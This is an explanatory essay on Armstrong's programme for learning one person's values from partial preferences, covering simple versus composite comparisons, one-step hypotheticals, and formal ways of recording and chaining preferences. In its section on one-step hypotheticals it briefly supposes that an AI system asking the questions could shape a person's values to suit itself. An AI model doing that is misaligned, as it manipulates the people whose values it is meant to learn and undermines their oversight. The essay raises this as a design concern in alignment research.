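# Partial preferences: simple and composite comparisons in learning human values

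## Learning what a person values from comparisons

Preference learning tries to find out what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings and answers to questions. Much of this evidence consists of comparisons, in which a person judges one outcome better than another. AI safety researchers want to use this evidence to give AI systems goals that match what people care about. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed a programme for building such a goal, for one person at a time, from many small comparisons.

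Suppose Ruth prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, and a week in the mountains to a week at home. A friend asks her to choose between the sea and home, and she says "the sea". She may have pictured both weeks and liked the sea better. Or she may have pictured neither and inferred the answer from her other two preferences. Armstrong raised this possibility in *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* (2019). His earlier *Simple and composite partial preferences* (2019) separates simple preferences, which come from one judgement in one mental model, from composite ones, which a person reaches by reasoning over several.

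Anyone trying to learn Ruth's values needs to know whether she compared the sea with home directly or inferred her answer from her two earlier ones. If she compared them directly, her latest answer is a third piece of evidence and a check on the other two, since she might have found that she would rather stay at home. If she inferred it, the learner still has only two pieces of evidence, because her answer could hardly have come out differently. And if she was wrong about the mountains, perhaps because she has forgotten how much it rains there, her latest answer rests on the same mistake. A learner that treats it as new evidence will be more confident than it should be, and may also place the sea too far above home.

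### Basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. For example, "Ruth prefers the sea to the mountains" states a preference, but "The sea is nice" does not because it makes no comparison.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, say 5 for the sea, 4 for the mountains and 1 for home. A preference's weight is its strength relative to the person's other preferences. With these numbers, Ruth's preference for the mountains over home weighs three times as much as her preference for the sea over the mountains. Armstrong also uses weight to measure how much it matters to get an ordering right. He grants in *Toy model piece 5* that the strength of a preference and the importance of ordering it correctly could diverge in other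 agents, but thinks they generally go together in humans, because someone who barely prefers one thing to another does not much mind if the order is reversed.

Transitivity is the rule that anyone who ranks A above B and B above D also ranks A above D. Ruth relies on it if she uses reasoning to conclude that she prefers the sea. Many economists treat transitivity as a condition of rationality, though philosophers have long argued over counterexamples.

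A preorder is a transitive ranking that counts each item as at least as good as itself but may leave some pairs unranked. Armstrong's example, in *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* (2019), is "the more people smile, the better the world is". This ranks two worlds that differ only in how many people smile, and leaves unranked any two that also differ in other ways. Unranked pairs make it harder to learn values from forced choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that if a fully rational person must choose between options she cannot compare, her choices look like those of someone who makes random errors.

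A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or about how to combine them. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gave the example of a person who wants to be thin and also wants the cake in front of them. Many people in that position want the long-term desire to count for more.

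### What behaviour leaves open

Instead of asking people to compare options, an AI system could try to infer what they want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to do this. It uses a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. But people make systematic mistakes, so the system has to decide which actions show what a person wants and which are errors.

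Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe a person by a pair: a reward function R and a planner p. The planner stands for all of the person's rationality and bias, and turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). Now define the negated planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

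(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

If the planner p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the worst action according to its reward function. Someone who pursues R perfectly and someone who always picks the worst action for −R therefore behave identically in every situation, so more observation will not tell them apart. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, even if it is only the trivial planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. The practical loss could be large. For any plan an AI system adopts, behaviour alone cannot rule out a reward function under which the plan falls short by at least half of the greatest possible shortfall.

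Preferring the simpler explanation does not help us choose between (p, R) and (−p, −R). Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. Turning one pair into the other takes only a little extra code, so the two are about equally simple. Preferring simplicity may even favor absurd explanations, because some of them are close to the simplest available. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which makes every action perfect. Both need hardly any code beyond the policy itself. An explanation that people would find sensible needs much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways this person's idea of a fair price, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine.

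The sign-flip and the low complexity of the absurd explanations are proved, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The sign-flip would hold even if this conjecture were false. An appendix to the 2017 preprint *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* extends the argument to measures of simplicity that count a program's running time.

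People infer each other's wishes from behaviour every day, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that people can do this because they share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions go beyond simplicity, and people did not learn them from observation. Mindermann and Armstrong connect this point to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case do not by themselves imply what ought to be.

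In two recent papers, recovering an agent's rewards requires information beyond its behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's long-run regret becomes negligible, behaviour generally reveals only the agent's favourite action in each situation. Once the observer assumes a particular pattern of error, in which a fixed formula makes better actions more probable, the observer can recover the rewards to within a bounded error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition under which an analyst can identify rewards exactly, but the analyst must already know of some policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation.

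### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong looks for a person's values inside their head, and the preprint illustrates why with a poker hand. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house that loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him with a big win, having judged from his manner that she will probably lose. These motives have exactly opposite rewards here but produce the same call. Someone who could inspect the procedure in Alice's head could tell which motive she had by checking whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above half, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below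 half.

Armstrong defines the basic unit, the partial preference, as a preference within one of a person's mental models that compares situations along one dimension, with other things held constant. *Partial preferences and models* gives the example of someone deciding whether to walk or run home. Their model might include how tired they are and whether a friend is waiting. It leaves out the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 probe, which stay in the background as long as they remain within a normal range. The probe's position would matter if it were about to land on the person. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that such a preference is partial both because it is only one of the person's many preferences and because its model covers only a small part of the world.

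This sets Armstrong apart from one tradition in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy economists have largely not followed him. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are judgements about which option is better all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes this and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of the kind Hausman seeks. Armstrong's partial preferences are mental, like Hausman's, but they come before any all-things-considered judgement. He trusts them over speech because when people knowingly lie about what they want, what they say differs from what they are modelling in their minds.

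Armstrong calls his definition a normative assumption. He chooses to count judgements in mental models as preferences, and does not claim to have discovered that they are. In the interview he described these judgements as the place "where we can assume that human preferences reside". No experiment could show the choice to be false, although people can argue about whether it leads to good results. One reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences* granted that such a model may often work, but doubted that anything in the mind actually is a preference and suspected that the word only names a pattern in how people act. The reader also worried that the model misses details that matter for AI alignment.

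The choice also means that a researcher must work out what the parts of a mental model refer to, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong would settle this by testing what each part helps predict. If a pattern of brain activity supposedly stands for rabbits, it should help predict when a rabbit is nearby or when the person is about to talk about rabbits.

Armstrong also expects that an AI system will need a theory of mind, the ability people have to interpret one another. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, he argues that developers will have to build it in deliberately because it is so hard to spell out. A reader replied that recognising cats is equally hard to spell out, and that general learning methods do it better than hand-made ones. Armstrong accepted that such methods might also work for theory of mind, given the right data, but said they would not determine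 what people want where their preferences are undefined. Training on human judgements would not remove the normative assumptions either, because the system would learn them from the people who made the judgements.

### One-step hypotheticals

People have very few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing an article is not thinking about politics or music, though they could immediately answer a question about either. To reach preferences that a person doesn't have in mind, Armstrong uses the one-step hypothetical, a short question that makes the person model a situation and judge it while changing the person as little as possible. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the prompt can also be an email or something on a television in the background, and the person only has to think about it, not reply.

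The prompt has to be short because a long one can use description and argument to lead people to conclusions they would not otherwise have reached. An AI system that both asks the questions and acts on the answers might end up shaping a person's values to suit itself. The prompt also has to come first, because each question changes the person a little. Armstrong imagines a period of perhaps a week and counts only the reaction to the first intervention within it.

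If Ruth's friend asked her to compare the sea with the mountains, then the mountains with home, and then the sea with home, only the first question meets Armstrong's condition. By the third question, Ruth had the first two comparisons fresh in her mind, which made it easiest to reason from them to an answer. To get a comparison of the sea with home that met the condition, the friend would have had to ask about it first.

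A person could be asked an enormous number of possible first questions, but only one can come first in any period, so almost all the answers that Armstrong's definition calls for will never be observed. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) works through the case of a person putting a price on a small violin. If a questioner could ask at many different times and in many different wordings, always as if for the first time, the prices would scatter widely around a mean of about 5.5. They would differ between morning, midday and evening, and also when the questioner mentioned, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. With all these answers, one could ask whether the person's liking for handmade things is strong and genuine or a passing reaction to a word. In practice, the questioner gets one answer, perhaps two, before the person's attitude to the violin shifts.

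The missing answers have to be estimated, and Armstrong suggests using the person's other valuations to do so. If they price most things differently in the evening and usually respond well to the word "handmade", a single answer about the violin can be corrected for both effects. How well this works depends on whether he is right to assume that people do not value each object in its own unique way. An AI system with a good enough model of the person's brain could instead simulate the missing answers.

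Armstrong does not expect a person's answers to be consistent with one another, especially on unfamiliar subjects, such as what rights a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have. When asked whether such questions uncover hidden preferences or force people to make up their minds on the spot, he said "a bit of both", and psychologists have evidence that asking can create a preference. He thinks the contradictions are informative because they follow patterns. Even a short question can prompt a long train of thought, as in his example of firefighters and a threatened relic, and the answer is then composite.

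### The 2019 research agenda

The agenda that Armstrong published in June 2019 uses one-step hypotheticals as its starting material. Its first task is to find a person's partial preferences and the weight of each. Armstrong regards this as the most important part and expects it to draw heavily on neuroscience. The next stage groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered. The agenda then combines them all into a single utility function, originally by simple addition and later by a fitting method, and the weights determine the compromise where two preferences conflict. Meta-preferences adjust the result by raising or lowering the weights of other preferences, and strong ones can change the method of combination itself. Armstrong wants a utility function mainly for its stability, since he expects preferences in any other form to drift depending on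 the order in which people face choices. He aims for an adequate synthesis that stays close to what the person started with, rather than one correct answer, and he would see it as a sign of failure if small changes in the procedure led to disaster.

In October 2019, Armstrong applied the procedure to an invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A month earlier, he had told the Future of Life Institute that contradiction was among the easier problems, and that the hard one was people's lack of any preferences about situations far outside their experience, where familiar concepts no longer clearly apply. By 2022, when he appeared on the AXRP episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was working on how an AI system should extend a learned concept to cases unlike any it has seen.

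## The difference between a simple and a composite preference

Armstrong introduced composite preferences in September 2019 to deal with questions that start a long deliberation. His example comes from the fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in Paris that April. The fire threatens a relic that some believers take to be part of the cross on which Jesus died. Ten firefighters could go in and save it, but there is a 10% chance that they will all die. Armstrong asks whether it is better that they go in.

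### One reasoned answer and two quick ones

Armstrong wrote out how he might think this through and marked each step that relied on an object-level preference (a preference about the world) or a meta-preference. The unmarked steps are mostly factual beliefs. The table groups all the steps by subject. Armstrong warns himself about status quo bias, the tendency to favour the way things are just because they are that way.

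| Subject | Factual beliefs | Object-level preferences | Meta-preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relic | It is not part of the True Cross. It is an important medieval artefact. | He does not want such things to perish. He does not much miss the ones that perished long ago. | He should beware of status quo bias. |
| Other people | Millions would appreciate the relic in future. Many believers, French people and lovers of history want it to survive. Visitors would enjoy the cathedral without it. | Future appreciation matters to him. So, to some extent, does the satisfaction of those who want the relic to survive. | |
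| The firefighters | They accept such risks as part of their profession. They are probably young. | He does not give them the extra weight he would give innocent victims. He cares how many years of life they could lose. | |
| The risk | There is a 10% chance of ten deaths. | | He should treat this as similar to one certain death, but without the thought that a particular person must die. |
| The verdict | | The relic is not worth saving here. | The relic's value and the value left in a human life are the right things to compare. |

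The verdict is a guess, and Armstrong adds that a lower risk or a more valuable relic would change his mind.

Most of the preferences in the table affect the verdict only through a belief. For example, Armstrong cares how many years of life the firefighters could lose, and this counts for more because he thinks they are young. Some entries could also go in a different column. He marks the comparison between a 10% chance of ten deaths and one certain death as a meta-preference, presumably because it is a rule for combining chances with outcomes. Both options have one expected death (0.1 × 10 = 1). But someone might reject the comparison because they think it is much worse for a fire station to lose a whole crew at once than to lose one person. That is a preference about the world, and they could hold it without having any view about how to combine preferences.

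Armstrong contrasts his deliberation with two answers he counts as simple. One person might say that no object of merely sentimental value is ever worth a human life. Another might say that millions have worshipped this relic, so it is worth one life or even ten. Each person forms a single model of the situation and makes a single comparison in it. They reach opposite conclusions, so being simple doesn't show that an answer is right.

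The three people would also respond differently if the risk changed. Let v be the value of the relic, measured in lives, and p the chance that all ten firefighters die. The expected number of deaths is 10p, so a person who thinks in expected deaths will send the crew in when v > 10p. In the example 10p = 1, and Armstrong says no, so his v is below 1. If p fell to 1%, then 10p would be 0.1 and he might well say yes. The person who would never trade a life for an object has a v of zero and would say no at any risk. The person who values the relic more than ten lives has a v above 10 and would send the crew to certain death. A learner that recorded only a "no" from both Armstrong and the person who would never make the trade could not tell that they would disagree about a safer rescue.

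### Why Armstrong leaves out the verdict

Armstrong describes his considered answer as a collection of partial preferences that a process of reasoning ties together. He does not count the answer itself as a partial preference, because he never had everything in the table in one mental model. He also treats the reasoning process as a meta-preference, because it determines what he considers and what he ignores. For example, he could have thought about the firefighters' families but did not.

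Recording the ingredients also has a practical use, because Armstrong's research agenda deals with mistaken beliefs by going back to the preferences behind them. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect to become happy and respected, the procedure records that they want happiness and respect. If they are deluded about what the relationship would bring, an AI system that uses the synthesis would steer them away from it. Similarly, if historians showed that the relic mattered far more than Armstrong had assumed, a learner that knew his reasons, and not only his verdict, could work out without asking him again that he might now send the crew in.

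Armstrong's markings complicate his position, because he gives the verdict the same mark as the basic preferences. He may do so because by the end he has reduced the problem to comparing two quantities, the value that the relic would add and the value left in a human life. This looks much like one comparison in one model, even though he needed many other judgements to build the model.

In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Daniel Hausman (2012) distinguishes partial evaluations, which rank options by one criterion, from total evaluations, which rank them by everything the person considers relevant. On his account, only total evaluations are preferences, and partial evaluations are inputs to them. In his example, Margaret Thatcher might object to state health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. To reach a total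 ranking, she has to weigh these grounds against each other, which takes more thought than asking what she enjoys and leaves more room for mistakes.

Hausman's *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* (2011) explains why economists need total evaluations. They want to predict what someone will choose, given that person's preferences, beliefs and constraints. They could not do this if another motive could compete with the preferences. Armstrong's fondness for medieval artefacts is therefore not a preference in the economist's sense, since it counts in favour of a rescue that he decides against.

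Hausman's argument gives Armstrong little reason to change his method, because they use preferences for different purposes. Hausman grants that total evaluations are useful for explaining and predicting choices but poor for understanding how people deliberate, and Armstrong draws his method's inputs from deliberation. Hausman also thinks nobody could make all the judgments needed to rank every alternative. So for most pairs of outcomes, a person has no considered verdict until someone raises the question and the person constructs one.

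"Total" also differs from "composite". Hausman allows a total evaluation to be careless or to rest partly on whim, as long as it covers whatever matters to the person. Someone who cares only about the firefighters' lives in this case can answer instantly, and their preference is total in Hausman's sense but simple in Armstrong's.

### Chains and weighings

If Ruth inferred that she prefers the sea to home by comparing each with a third outcome, the mountains, she made a chained comparison. In most of the relic reasoning, Armstrong instead compares only two outcomes, weighing several considerations for and against each. Both answers are composite because they draw on several preferences, but they are open to different mistakes.

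If Ruth used a chain of comparisons through the mountains, forgetting the rain there puts her answer in doubt, even though that rain doesn't affect a week by the sea or at home. If she compared the sea with home directly, the rain wouldn't matter, but forgetting the hotel bill could make her answer wrong. To check her answer, a learner should ask about the mountains if she used a chain, and about what she left out if she compared the two directly.

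The relic reasoning also contains a short chain, because Armstrong swaps the actual risk for one certain death before comparing it with the relic. There are three outcomes in play:

- L: the firefighters stay out and the relic is lost.
- C: the relic survives at the price of one certain death.
- R: the firefighters go in for the relic, with a 10% chance that all ten die.

Armstrong prefers L to C, treats C and R as about equally bad, and infers that he prefers L to R. But suppose he dislikes C mainly because somebody would have to pick the person who dies. That reason does not apply to R, so he might prefer R to L if he compared them directly. C and R have the same expected deaths but differ in other ways he cares about. Armstrong guards against this by setting aside the thought that a particular person must die, a precaution he needs only because he uses C to compare L and R.

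Someone who weighed L against R directly could make other mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the wishes of French people or counting the same benefit twice. Armstrong lists the millions who would appreciate the relic in future, and then the believers, French people and lovers of history who want it to survive. Many people probably belong to both groups, so he may count some of the benefit to them twice.

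A chain can also fail when the person reports every link accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Schumm's in which someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive, and box 2 to box 3 because its green ball is more attractive. In each comparison, the other colours are equally good. By chaining these judgements, she would conclude that she prefers box 1 to box 3. But when she compares those two boxes directly, she prefers box 3, because its blue ball is more attractive and the two red balls strike her as equally attractive, as do the two green ones.

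The red ball in box 1 beats the one in box 2, yet the one in box 3 ties with both. This could happen if the third ball fell between the other two and differed from each by too little for her to notice. In the encyclopedia's row of a thousand coffee cups, each cup has one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the differences add up, so anyone can tell the first cup from the last.

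A direct weighing avoids this problem but depends on what the person has in mind at the time. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, model this dependence. They call a property motivationally salient if the person focuses on it when forming a preference, and they write M for the set of salient properties. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She likes x at least as much as y when the salient properties of x rank at least as high as those of y:

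x ≽ₘ y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}.

In Dietrich and List's example, someone is choosing a cake. She ranks the combination of sweet and healthy highest, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When she considers both properties, she prefers a cake that is only healthy to one that is only sweet. When she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet one, because no property she is considering favours the healthy one. Her weighing relation is the same in both cases. Similarly, a person might give one answer about the relic when thinking about its history and another when thinking about how young the firefighters are, without any change in what they value.

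The two routes also differ in how much a learner can get from the answer. Ruth's chained answer adds nothing to her earlier two. The learner can infer from Armstrong's "no" that he values the relic at less than one life. His list of considerations is not enough to infer this, because someone with the same list could weigh them differently and send the crew in.

### Having a reason and reasoning to a preference

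Long before Armstrong, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew a related distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic preferences in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Liu (2011), in *Reasoning about Preference Dynamics*, quotes von Wright's example of someone who prefers claret, a red wine, to hock, a white one. If they prefer claret because a doctor told them it is better for the stomach, the preference is extrinsic, since a judgement about what is better is a reason for it. If they simply like claret more, the preference is intrinsic.

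Extrinsic preferences are not always composite. A drinker who follows the doctor's advice may compare only what the two wines do to the stomach. Ruth's inferred preference is composite, but it is hard to place in von Wright's scheme. She bases it only on her two other preferences, both of which may be intrinsic. She has not simply found that she likes the sea better than home, and she has not identified any respect in which it is better.

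Von Wright set extrinsic preferences aside and studied "a subject's intrinsic preferences on one occasion only". Armstrong's restriction to a person's first reactions within a short period is similar. But von Wright also made transitivity a law of his logic, so Ruth's third preference follows from her first two, and the notation for it is the same whether or not she ever compared the sea with home. Recording whether she made that comparison requires adding something to the logic.

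*Changing for the Better* (Liu, 2008) adds reasons for preferences, as a list of properties in order of priority. On the usual reading, a person prefers whichever option does better on the highest property on which the two differ. Someone who puts human life at the top will refuse to risk the firefighters, however many other things they care about further down. They may know everything in Armstrong's table and still decide on one comparison. So a long list of things that someone values does not show that their answer is composite, because that also depends on how many of them they used.

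*The Utility of Pleasure Is a Pain for Decision Theory* compares basic desires to the axioms of a deductive theory and derivative desires to its theorems. The comparison fits Ruth's chain quite well, since she could write the chain as a short proof with transitivity as one of the premises. It fits the relic less well, because no rule of deduction determines how many visitors' enjoyment makes up for a life.

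It is unclear whether even Ruth can reason from two preferences to a third, as people do with beliefs. Rationality requires people to believe what obviously follows from their other beliefs, and they can often meet this requirement by reasoning. In *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), the philosopher John Broome asks whether people can also reason their way to transitive preferences, if rationality requires them.

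Broome distinguishes reasoning with attitudes, in which a person forms a new attitude from the ones they have, from reasoning about attitudes, in which they work out what their attitudes are. Ruth might think, "I prefer the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home, and I am a consistent person, so I must prefer the sea to home." She is reasoning about her preferences, as a friend could do on her behalf, and she reaches a belief about herself. That belief could be false, because she might picture the two weeks and find that she would rather stay at home. To reason with her preferences, she would have to go straight from favouring the sea over the mountains, and the mountains over home, to favouring the sea over home. She would then want the sea more, whether or not she had any belief about what she wants.

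If people can only reason about their preferences, Armstrong is right to keep chained answers separate, and for a stronger reason than the one he gives. Ruth's answer would be a prediction of a preference, so a learner should treat it as cautiously as any other prediction. If people can also reason with their preferences, Ruth may form a real, new preference by reasoning. "Composite" would then describe how she acquired it, and Armstrong would need a further argument for leaving it out.

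The answer matters to decision theorists because many of them hold that people's preferences ought to be transitive, which would be odd advice if people had no way of following it. Ruth could try to make her preferences transitive by reasoning about value. She might believe that a holiday by the sea would be better than one in the mountains, and that the mountains would be better than home, and infer that the sea would be better than home. This is ordinary reasoning from beliefs to another belief, and she could still find that she does not want to go to the sea.

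### How sharp the boundary is

Armstrong counts a preference as simple if it is one comparison in one model, but that model can be quite detailed. His example in *One-step hypothetical preferences* is gossip about a group of friends, in which X is sleeping with Y but A wrongly thinks that Y is sleeping with Z. A person who values honesty may judge this worse than the same situation without A's false belief. Describing the two situations formally requires a variable for each possible affair and more variables for what each friend believes about the others, yet people follow gossip like this without effort. The preference is simple because it is a single comparison between situations that differ only in what A believes.

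A quick answer that draws on many considerations is harder to classify. A fire chief who hears about the relic might say no at once. She may have a single rule about risking a crew for an object, or twenty years of fires may have taught her to weigh a dozen things together, including the building, the crew and the odds, without being able to list them. On Dietrich and List's model, the same weighing relation produces a person's answer whether one property is salient or several. A one-line answer and a long deliberation would then differ in how many properties the person has in mind, which is a matter of degree. Armstrong's criterion needs a cut-off, and neither the chief's speed nor her own account of her reasons would show which side of it she falls on.

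A chain can also turn into a direct reaction with practice. Suppose Ruth first chose the sea over home by inference and has given the same answer every summer since. By now she may answer by imagining the beach and her living room, without thinking of the mountains. She then uses one model and makes one comparison, so her preference passes Armstrong's test. But if she has never checked the original inference, she may still be repeating an old mistake about the mountains. Whether her answer is independent evidence therefore depends on how she came by it as well as on what she thinks about now.

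People's conclusions can become preferences much faster than this. A reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences* suggested that someone might give a random answer about the rights of a Neanderthal tribe, and later find reasons why it had to be true. Armstrong replied that this was not really relevant, because his definition includes only first reactions. His reply addresses the effects of the researcher's own questions, but not the arguments people have with friends, or with themselves, before any researcher arrives. If Armstrong thought hard about the relic in April and by September simply felt that old objects are not worth firefighters' lives, a researcher who asked him in September would find a simple preference that he had reached by reasoning.

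A more radical objection is that the mind may contain no discrete preferences to sort into simple and composite. The reader who called preferences a pattern in how people act gave the example of someone who prefers an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. Armstrong treats this as a preference that depends on circumstances. The reader agreed that such conditions remove many apparent contradictions, but worried that they had been so easy to overlook. If people can miss a condition in a choice between two pieces of fruit, a comparison that looks simple may have other inputs nobody has noticed.

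A commenter on the research agenda argued that a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only relative to some model of that person. On this view, once developers have chosen a model and a procedure for learning values, an AI system has no further "actual preferences" to check its results against. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he speaks of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one. If the commenter is right, the line between simple and composite preferences also depends on the model, so one of Ruth's preferences could be simple under one reasonable model of her and composite under another.

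Without settling what preferences are, a learner can still ask whether Ruth would answer differently about the sea and home if she changed her mind about the mountains. The question is about how her answers depend on one another, so it makes sense even if her preferences are only patterns in what she does. It also separates the two possible histories of her practised reaction. Suppose she hears about the rain and stops liking the mountains. If she then becomes unsure about the sea and home as well, her answer still depended on the chain. If she keeps choosing the sea, her answer may already have been independent of the chain, although the news might also have led her to compare the sea and home directly for the first time.

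## How partial preferences are written down, and what follows by chaining them

To find out which of Ruth's answers depend on which others, a learner has to write down what she compared and work out what follows. Between March and September 2019, Armstrong tried three ways of writing down a partial preference. He dropped the first because it could not express some ordinary preferences, and the second because it allowed too much.

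### Foreground and background

*Partial preferences and models* splits the description of a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which cover everything else. A partial preference picks out two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the person judges that

(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every background z within the normal range.

For example, someone may prefer a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin. Given any ordinary world, they prefer the version with the ice cream added to the version with the kick added.

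People can be badly wrong about the background without it affecting their preference. Someone deciding whether to run home will make the same choice whether they believe malaria kills thousands of people a year or millions. Only a background outside the normal range, such as a space probe about to land on them, could change the decision.

This definition can't express "the more people smile, the better the world is". That preference ranks three smiles above two and two above one, but the definition fixes only two foreground values, so it can't rank three worlds that share a background. Armstrong could have written a separate preference for each number of smiles, but that would turn one simple thought into a very long list.

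The definition also assumes that foreground and background combine freely, which they often don't. For example, a village could not hold 10²⁰ people, though a civilisation spread over many stars might. One reader imagined a space of possible worlds made of two Möbius strips, with every world on one strip better than every world on the other. The definition can fail to capture even this preference because of the strips' twist. The reader admitted that the example was artificial, but wanted AI safety methods to work even if our understanding of physics is mistaken.

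### Preorders

In July 2019 Armstrong redefined a partial preference as a preorder. Write w(n, v) for a world in which n people smile and v describes everything else. The preference for more smiles is then

w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) if and only if v = v′ and n ≤ m.

For each background v, this puts the worlds in a single chain, from no smiles upwards. Armstrong gave the worlds in a chain evenly spaced utilities centred on zero. A chain of three worlds gets −2, 0 and 2, and a chain of five gets −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Any world the preference doesn't rank gets 0.

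A reader objected that this treats good and bad worlds alike. Suppose someone thinks that once everyone has food, water and shelter, more social connection is better. The same person thinks that if they lived in extreme poverty, they would want to live in a country with a good safety net. No world belongs to both chains. With three worlds in each, the utilities are:

| Utility | Everyone's needs are met | The person lives in extreme poverty |
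|---|---|---|
| 2 | Strong social connection | Good safety net |
| 0 | Some connection | Weak safety net |
| −2 | Little connection | No safety net |

Both columns average zero. Worse, extreme poverty with a good safety net scores four points above a comfortable life with little connection, though nothing the person has said supports this. They probably also have a preference for meeting everyone's needs, and recording it would move the columns apart. Until then, the method treats the columns as equal on average even though the person never compared them.

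Armstrong dropped the definition for a different reason, which was that preorders come in far too many shapes. They can branch and rejoin, and he needed a complicated fitting procedure to turn the awkward ones into utilities. They can also contain circles. His example is the opinion that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. This puts Melbourne at least as high as Sydney, Perth at least as high as Melbourne, and Sydney at least as high as Perth. By transitivity, all three cities tie, so the preorder loses the opinion that they get nicer. A preorder would also turn the circle of preferences over the three boxes of Christmas ornaments into a tie.

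Preorders also share a drawback with von Wright's logic. They are transitive, so they rank the sea above home even if Ruth never compared the two.

### A map from each world to a worse one

In September 2019 Armstrong proposed a third definition in *Toy model piece #4*. A partial preference is now a map l that takes each world in some set X to the world it is better than:

x > l(x) for every x in X.

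The map l has to be one-to-one, so it never sends two different worlds to the same one. In the ice cream example, l swaps the ice cream for the kick. For the preference that more people are better than fewer, l removes one person and leaves everything else alone. Applying l repeatedly removes people one at a time until nobody is left. Because l is one-to-one, it divides the worlds it covers into separate chains and cycles, without the branches that preorders allow.

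In a chain, a world is n units better than the world n steps below it. In a cycle, all worlds get the same utility. Armstrong then divides the differences in each chain by its number of steps, so that the top is 1 above the bottom. Suppose Ruth's map sends the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home. If home counts as 0, the mountains get ½ and the sea gets 1. A chain of five holidays would get 1, ¾, ½, ¼ and 0.

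Dividing by the number of steps has odd effects when chains differ greatly in length. Suppose a village can hold a thousand people and a planet a trillion. Adding one person then raises the village's utility by a thousandth and the planet's by a trillionth, so the extra villager counts a billion times as much only because the village can hold fewer people.

The map fixes utility differences only within a chain, so it doesn't determine how the average utility of good worlds compares with that of bad worlds. Armstrong considered extending the utilities to compare separate chains, but found that this didn't work when combining several preferences.

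A reader asked how the map could handle "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches". A function cannot send apples to both. Armstrong answered that he would split this into two preferences, apples over bananas and apples over peaches. Someone who prefers both the sea and the mountains to staying at home, without comparing the two trips, also needs two maps, because a one-to-one map can send only one of the trips to home. A single preorder can express either preference while leaving the remaining pair unranked.

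How much the split matters is debatable. "Apples over both" may be two judgements expressed in one sentence, in which case Armstrong is right to record two preferences. The reader came to hold a similar view, and suggested that the definition was never meant for composite statements. But someone who likes apples best among fruit seems to have one thought, which the map definition splits into a separate preference for each other fruit.

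Another reader pointed out that Armstrong could have defined the same thing as a special preorder made only of separate chains and cycles. Armstrong agreed that the two were equivalent, but found the map closer to what people have in mind. Both give the same utilities, though the map contains slightly more information. A preorder makes all the Australian cities tie whether the person thinks they get nicer clockwise or anticlockwise, while the map records the direction.

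The map is also better for recording which comparisons Ruth made. It sends the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home, so the learner gets sea over home only by applying it twice. If Ruth also compared the sea with home directly, the learner has to record that in a second map, because the first already sends the sea to the mountains. So the restriction that makes "apples over both" awkward also helps the learner keep direct comparisons separate from derived ones.

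### Transitive closure

Suppose a learner has recorded A over B, B over C and C over D. The transitive closure of this record is the smallest transitive relation that contains it. To build it, the learner starts with the record and adds X over Z wherever X is over Y and Y is over Z, until there is nothing left to add. Here that adds A over C, B over D and A over D. One outcome is above another in the closure exactly when a chain of recorded comparisons leads from the first down to the second.

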